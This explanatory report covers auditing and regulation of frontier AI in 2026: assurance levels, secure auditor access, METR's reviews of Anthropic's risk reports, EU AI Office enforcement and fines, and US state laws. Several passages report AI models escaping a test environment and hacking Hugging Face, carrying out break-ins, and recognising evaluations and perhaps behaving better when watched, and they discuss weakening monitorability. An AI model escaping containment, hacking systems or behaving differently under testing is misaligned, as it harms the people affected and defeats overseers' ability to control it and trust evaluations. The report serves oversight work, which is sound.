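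| AAL-4 | The same breadth, with continuous checking | Very little, because the auditor can rule out significant deception | Research, because it is not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems. At AAL-1, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring and test it on one system. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview engineers, inspect alerts from the past six months and compare the list of monitored agents with records of computer use. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that no agents were running on computers missing from those records, which would mean accounting for all of the company's computing power without relying on what the company says.

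AAL-1 is the best third-party assessment available today, so developers would only have to match existing good practice to meet the recommended baseline. AAL-2 would be a real change because most outside assessments still use public information and products.

Several objections concern practicality. Audits cost more at each level, and according to the proposal, automation will remove only some of the costs. This is a good reason to concentrate the deepest audits on a handful of companies, but not to exempt those companies, since they can afford them more easily than a hospital can afford an audit of its hiring software.

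Secrecy is a more serious problem, because an auditor at AAL-2 would see information that competitors and hostile governments want. The proposal argues that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. It suggests on-site access and confidentiality terms, which Casper and colleagues also favour, and letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material.

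The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. People who understand frontier models can usually work for the developers instead, and the proposal includes waiting periods before anyone moves between auditing and working for a developer. These would protect auditors' independence but reduce the number of people available. If governments made AAL-2 compulsory next year, many audits labelled AAL-2 might not meet its standard.

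Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several contributors come from organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in demand for such work. But they acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards to check against. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, which could happen after a new model or a serious incident.

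### How can outsiders get access securely?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, examines the secrecy problem and identifies seven security risks. The table lists them with illustrative examples of how each could arise and what might prevent it.

| Risk | How it could arise in an audit | Possible control |
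|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A hacker copies the weights from an auditor's computer | Keep the weights on the developer's machines |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains an imitation on thousands of the model's answers | Limit and record the auditor's queries |
| Model manipulation | An intruder alters the model during testing | Test a separate copy |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A method of defeating the safeguards leaks | Restrict the finding to named people until the developer has fixed the fault |
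| Accidental exposure | An auditor saves confidential results in a shared folder | Provide only the data that the test needs |
| Credential compromise | A criminal steals an auditor's password | Require a physical security key as well |
| Access persistence | An auditor's account still works after the contract ends | Set an expiry date for every account |

Hurel and colleagues then pair these risks with six kinds of access, from sending queries to the model to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. Each combination gets a severity rating, which helps the developer and the evaluator choose controls. The controls can be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

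This makes it harder for a company to refuse access by citing security in general terms. If the company objects to an auditor reading its training records, it can name the risk, and the auditor can offer a control, such as reading the records in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. If the company still refused, it would need a better explanation.

The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed opinions, not measured rates of theft or leakage. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part alongside evaluators. The framework does not cover access by government regulators, who may need to see more than private evaluators do and could be bigger targets for foreign spies.

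### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models. Its 186-page second report, covering February to July 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The rating covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where, for example, an AI agent could sabotage safety research inside the company.

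Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on eight claims. Three of them show the structure of the argument:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has not discovered, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned in known ways or only in some contexts, safeguards such as monitoring will probably prevent a catastrophe.

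The first claim becomes weaker as models improve. A company that has no other argument may have a safe model this year but be unable to show that next year's is safe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without testing the models or searching company records, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more to work from in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material.

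In October 2026, the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that appeared in the internal report but not in the public one. Readers of the public version could follow Anthropic's argument and read METR's verdict, but could not examine those examples or judge how serious they were.

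Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor edits after Anthropic commented on a draft but changed no conclusions. The review still contained criticism, which is evidence that Anthropic did not control its conclusions in this case. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers may soften a sentence they expect the company to reject. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the criticisms.

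METR (2026) had already reached a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

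A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would be accurate for both reviews but would mislead most readers, because an auditor can believe a conclusion and still find that the company has not proved it. In a financial audit, missing evidence would normally affect the auditor's opinion even if the auditor thought the accounts were right. Reviewers of frontier developers likewise need to judge the risk and the company's evidence separately.

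### More access for the auditor, less evidence for the public

Five days before METR published the October review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but kept the right to redact some sensitive information. The October review came from an earlier engagement without this access.

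The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The finding about the threshold is more useful than general agreement about risk, because a company's policy can attach consequences to crossing a threshold.

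A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could give its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

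Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of faster AI research could help competitors speed up their own. However, METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outside scientists might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this in September. Ajeya Cotra works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views. She argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could help write standards, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her argument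 is strongest on this last point, because someone who sees only verdicts cannot tell whether METR did its job well.

Giving an auditor access can uncover problems before the auditor writes anything. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for break-ins and found three. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

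An outside team can check very little by hand. Six evaluators who each read 200 transcripts a day without a break would need about 1,100 years to read 481 million, so they have to rely on sampling and on AI reviewers. When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking, so evaluators should plant known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and measure how many the reviewer finds.

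In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and ties too close for an independent auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before the November reports showed that METR would publish unwelcome findings. Those reports weaken the charge that METR can't criticise Anthropic, but they don't give METR the power to make Anthropic act.

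Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with the evaluator METR.

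### The limits of testing behaviour

Much of the evidence about misalignment comes from placing a model in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does. This method works well for a CV-scoring tool, which cannot distinguish a test CV from a real one. It may be less reliable for a frontier model, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would.

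Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misconduct. By the calculation used for the hospital's files, the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, and suspicion might change its behaviour, only the other 40 clearly resemble real use. With 40 clean results, the true rate could be as high as about 7% at the same confidence level. This limit assumes that the 40 are typical and that the model stated every suspicion it had.

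The 96% figure does not show that the model was hiding anything. The model may behave the same way in tests and in real work, or it may suspect a test so often in real work that the tests are still a fair guide. An evaluator can't determine from behaviour in the tests which of these is true. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than it believes.

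Evaluators can also use the text that models write while reasoning as evidence. A second AI system can read this text, along with the model's actions, and raise an alarm. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. These findings come from tests of actual models, so they are stronger evidence than *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which used 25 expert interviews and a literature review to assess how oversight was likely to change.

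Training can make the problem worse. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because it is aligned or because training taught it to do well on them. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, but each improvement may work only until the next model learns to recognise the new scenarios as tests.

AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, which is a further reason to audit the company. An evaluator with employee-like access can examine what agents did during months of ordinary work, when they were less likely to treat the situation as a test. Training records can show whether the developer rewarded the model for passing the tests that the developer now cites as evidence. Access to the model's internals may reveal that it detected a test even if its text never mentions one. If this evidence is inconclusive, the company can limit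 what the model can access, which protects people even when the evaluators are wrong about the model's aims.

### Private auditors or resident government evaluators?

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

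Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. The comparison fits government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act better than it fits METR. A bank cannot remove its supervisors after a critical report, and the supervisors can order changes. A government evaluator's employer would also not depend on the company's goodwill for access the following year, as private auditors do even when nobody pays them for the work.

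Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't guarantee that the problems they find get fixed. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Officials who spend years in a company's offices may also come to share its view of what is normal, so evaluators would need to rotate between companies.

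Governments can build the necessary skills. Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. They also report that in 2025 the United States refocused its equivalent body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on national security, including the risks of foreign AI systems. A change of government could redirect resident evaluators in the same way, and officials might classify findings that a nonprofit would publish. Government testing also carries risks, since AISI has had an incident during its own tests.

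Private evaluators can move between countries and recruit faster than government agencies, and several of them can study the same question and disagree publicly. A US official placed inside a US company would answer to the US government, which would be of little help to a European hospital that relies on the same model.

A better arrangement would give a public authority the right of entry and the power to order changes, and let it appoint private specialists for particular investigations. The authority should also decide disputes about redactions. At present, the company that benefits from the secrecy decides what to remove, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, though it may have had good reasons for every removal. An official who had read the full text could protect real trade secrets and publish the rest.

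## What do regulators do when a company fails to comply?

Regulators can force a developer to make changes, unlike private evaluators such as METR. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. In the member states, market surveillance authorities have similar powers over AI systems such as the CV-ranking tool.

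### From a question to a fine

A regulator usually starts by asking for information and takes stronger measures if the answer is missing or unsatisfactory.

| Step | AI Office, for a general-purpose model | National authority, for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Asks the developer for documents and explanations | Asks the vendor for its technical file and the hospital for its logs |
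| Document review | Compares the answers with the Act and the Code of Practice | Compares the file with Articles 8 to 15 |
| Evaluation | Tests the model or appoints independent experts to do so | Tests the tool, and can obtain its data sets and source code |
| Order to correct | Requires the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk | Sets a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days |
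| Restriction or withdrawal | Has the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled across the EU | Does the same in its own country and informs the other states |
| Fine | Decides under the Act itself | Decides under national law, within the Act's maximum |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, so the national authority can't enforce them against the CV vendor yet. Once the duties start, the authority can also use Article 80 to examine a system whose provider claims it isn't high-risk, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Under Article 82, it can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That could help the applicants with career breaks, whom the tool might harm even if the vendor and the hospital had followed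 every rule.

The AI Office supervises AI models and some AI systems, including systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI in regulated products, some high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The AI Office's enforcement procedure isn't final. In November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, was still commenting on a draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

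The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure for general-purpose models. When the Commission wants to evaluate a model, it must specify the access it needs and set a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's queries, which keeps the test questions secret.

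Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the past 12 months. This protects the expert's independence, but it could count against the people who know the developer's models best.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the evidence. The Commission either reaches a decision or closes the case, which it can reopen if the company gave it misleading information. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach at first sight, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

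### The maximum fines

Article 99 sets the limits for AI systems and Article 101 those for general-purpose models.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Breaking most other duties of providers, deployers and notified bodies | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
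| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, withholding information or access, or ignoring an order | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two figures normally applies, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit in the first three rows is the lower one. If the CV vendor has a turnover of €20 million, it therefore risks at most €600,000 for breaking its duties as a provider, not €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that, for general-purpose models, a company can be fined for refusing an information request even if it has built nothing unsafe.

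The hospital's penalty is less certain. Each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine public bodies. The 3% fine, as the EU adopted it in 2024, covers a deployer's general duties but not the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The penalty for a missing FRIA therefore depends on national law and could vary widely between countries.

### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

A maximum fine deters a company only if the company thinks it might have to pay. The calculation is the same as for New York City's fines:

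expected cost per year = chance of a fine × size of the fine

A 1% chance each year of a €15 million fine costs a company an average of €150,000 a year. A company that considered only this cost would break the rule whenever doing so saved more than that.

The 1% combines several probabilities. Suppose a regulator examines 10% of companies each year, finds the breach in half of those that have one, and fines a fifth of the companies it catches:

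0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01

Doubling the chance that a violation is detected, proven or punished would double the expected cost of noncompliance. More staff would help regulators detect violations, better access to evidence would help them prove violations, and a greater willingness to punish would make penalties more likely. Doubling the maximum fine would have the same effect only if regulators then imposed larger fines.

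| Company | Maximum fine at 3% or €15 million | Expected cost at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| CV vendor with €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €6,000 |
| Larger company with €500 million turnover | €15 million | €150,000 |
| Model developer with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €3 million |

The fine is a weak threat to the small vendor. The Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which equals four to seven years of expected fines. An order to withdraw the tool would cost the vendor more. If the tool brings in a quarter of its revenue, the vendor would lose €5 million in sales from a year off the market, more than eight times the maximum fine.

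These calculations assume that companies know the odds and care only about the average cost. Many don't know the odds, and some will comply because customers ask for evidence or because managers want to obey the law. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum penalty, so the real expected cost is lower than the table shows. The figures are still useful for comparing enforcement policies.

### The AI Office's first four months with its powers

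The obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate breaches or fine anyone. Just before the Commission gained these powers, the unit that would use them had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

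The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the authorities, so he has seen the process from their side.

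In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies.

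The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The requests were public by 1 September, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies in the dozens. The unit had 36 staff, roughly one for each company asked about copyright.

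In October the EU AI Office questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about break-ins their models had carried out that summer. OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the Office sent both companies requests after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

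The answers evidently left questions open, because in November the Commission asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as recent reports suggest

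The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that it was preparing cases against both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far, the Office has used only the first two enforcement steps. Opening proceedings would mean only that it suspects a breach.

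### Does the AI Act cover an accident during testing?

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that a company's risk assessment had failed. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, so the alleged breach would be the poor assessment. This argument is stronger for a model that customers were already using, since the exemption covers only the period before release. For a model that the company had never sold, the Commission would need a broader reading of the law.

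If the exemption covers every test, the Act doesn't apply during testing, even though frontier models have already done harm at that stage. If it covers very little, the Commission could end up supervising ordinary laboratory work that endangers nobody. The EU's courts would have the final say, and a case could take years.

### How many countries have a working authority?

On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline for naming market surveillance and notifying authorities, 9 of the 27 EU member states had both in place, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had named one of them, announced a plan or proposed a law, and 6 had designated no authority.

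The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Only Italy is among the EU's largest countries, and the nine together have about a fifth of its population. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were in the middle group. Some of them may have finished since June, and Poland's lower house had passed its law six days before the count.

Designating an authority also doesn't ensure that it can enforce the rules. The count of designated authorities doesn't show how many inspectors each one has or whether any of them could evaluate a scoring model. Arrangements vary widely. Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. A complaint in Ireland could therefore pass through several offices before reaching the right one.

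The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can make one. But the page's list of national contact points had names for only eight states, three of them awaiting final adoption. It had none for Denmark, although Danish law had named an authority in August 2025. The Commission can take legal action against a state that appoints nobody.

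All 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. These bodies can demand the documents that companies keep under the Act when their own work requires it. A rejected applicant in a country with no market surveillance authority may do best to start with one of them.

### Cooperation first, or verification?

Since August 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with model developers about their methods for assessing and reducing risk. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

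The Office has good reasons to try dialogue first. Methods for testing frontier models change every few months, and the developers know more about them than the Office does. A company that expects a fine for every weakness it admits will put less in writing. Dialogue is also faster than a legal case, which matters when a model could be obsolete before a court rules. And a unit of 36 people can't fully investigate every developer, so it has to save full investigations for the companies that won't cooperate.

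A regulator that relies on cooperation learns mostly what the company chooses to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

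Computing power is a good example because a developer could avoid the duties for systemic risk by understating it. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 training calculations, just below the Act's limit of 10^25. An inspector who obtains the data centre's records finds that the training run used 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second:

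10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

An inspector could discover that the model is over the limit from chip and electricity records, but not from discussing the company's safety methods. Test results are harder to verify because the inspector has to repeat the test with the same version of the model and the same settings.

The October requests support combining the two approaches. The AI Office had been in contact with both companies, found their voluntary documents insufficient, and then used its formal powers. Dialogue works better when a company knows that the regulator can do this. In New York City, where the agency responsible for hiring tools also began with education, employers had little reason to expect stronger action to follow. The Office now has to show that it can verify the answers it receives, and it hasn't yet publicly announced an evaluation of any model under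 its new powers.

### The United States: publish, report and go to court

No US federal agency has powers equivalent to the AI Office's, but California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

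Under California's SB 53, a company that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law, although the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The state can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

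New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have regulated ordinary systems such as hiring and lending tools. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and deployers to write impact assessments. The state postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law is due to start in January 2027 and relies on notices and explanations to the people affected instead of impact assessments.

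State governments can also go to court. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has confirmed that its models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, but that doesn't settle whether the attack was foreseeable, the safeguards were inadequate, or OpenAI broke any law. No ruling on those allegations had been reported by early December.

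In an AI Office case, the European Commission investigates and sets the fine, and the company can then appeal to the courts. In California, the state has to sue and persuade a court before the company can be fined. A lawsuit usually takes longer, but lawyers can obtain internal documents and question employees under oath, and some of that evidence may become public. If the two sides settle early, the public may learn very little.

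### What can a regulator learn from public evidence?

Regulators, prosecutors and complainants often start with public information. A May 2026 study of AI incidents by Mumtaz and colleagues shows how much they can learn from it. The researchers took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and removed those from before 2020 and those about subjects such as scams and copyright. They checked the remaining 480 against the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and classified each as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

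| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the AI Act's monitoring after sale | 77.1% of 480 incidents |
| No evidence of a report to the authorities, where the AI Act's rule on serious incidents applied | 82.9% |
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |
| Non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks | 9.8% |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with the GDPR | 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered |

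The GDPR result is the most useful for a regulator. Of 219 incidents, the researchers could classify 9 as non-compliant and 8 as compliant, which left 202 undecided. In many of those 202 cases, the company may have done a careful data protection assessment without publishing it, since the GDPR doesn't generally require publication.

The same problem affects the AI Act figures. When a report didn't mention monitoring, the researchers mostly counted the incident as non-compliant with the AI Act, but when information about data protection was missing, they usually put the incident in the undecided group. Part of the difference between 77.1% and 92.2% may therefore come from the coding rules, not from how companies behaved. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems also hadn't taken effect.

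More than half of the incidents ended with the system being recalled or suspended, often without any order from an AI regulator. But this mostly happened after harm had occurred and outsiders had put pressure on the company. Publicity can thus achieve some of what a regulator would, but only for failures that outsiders notice.
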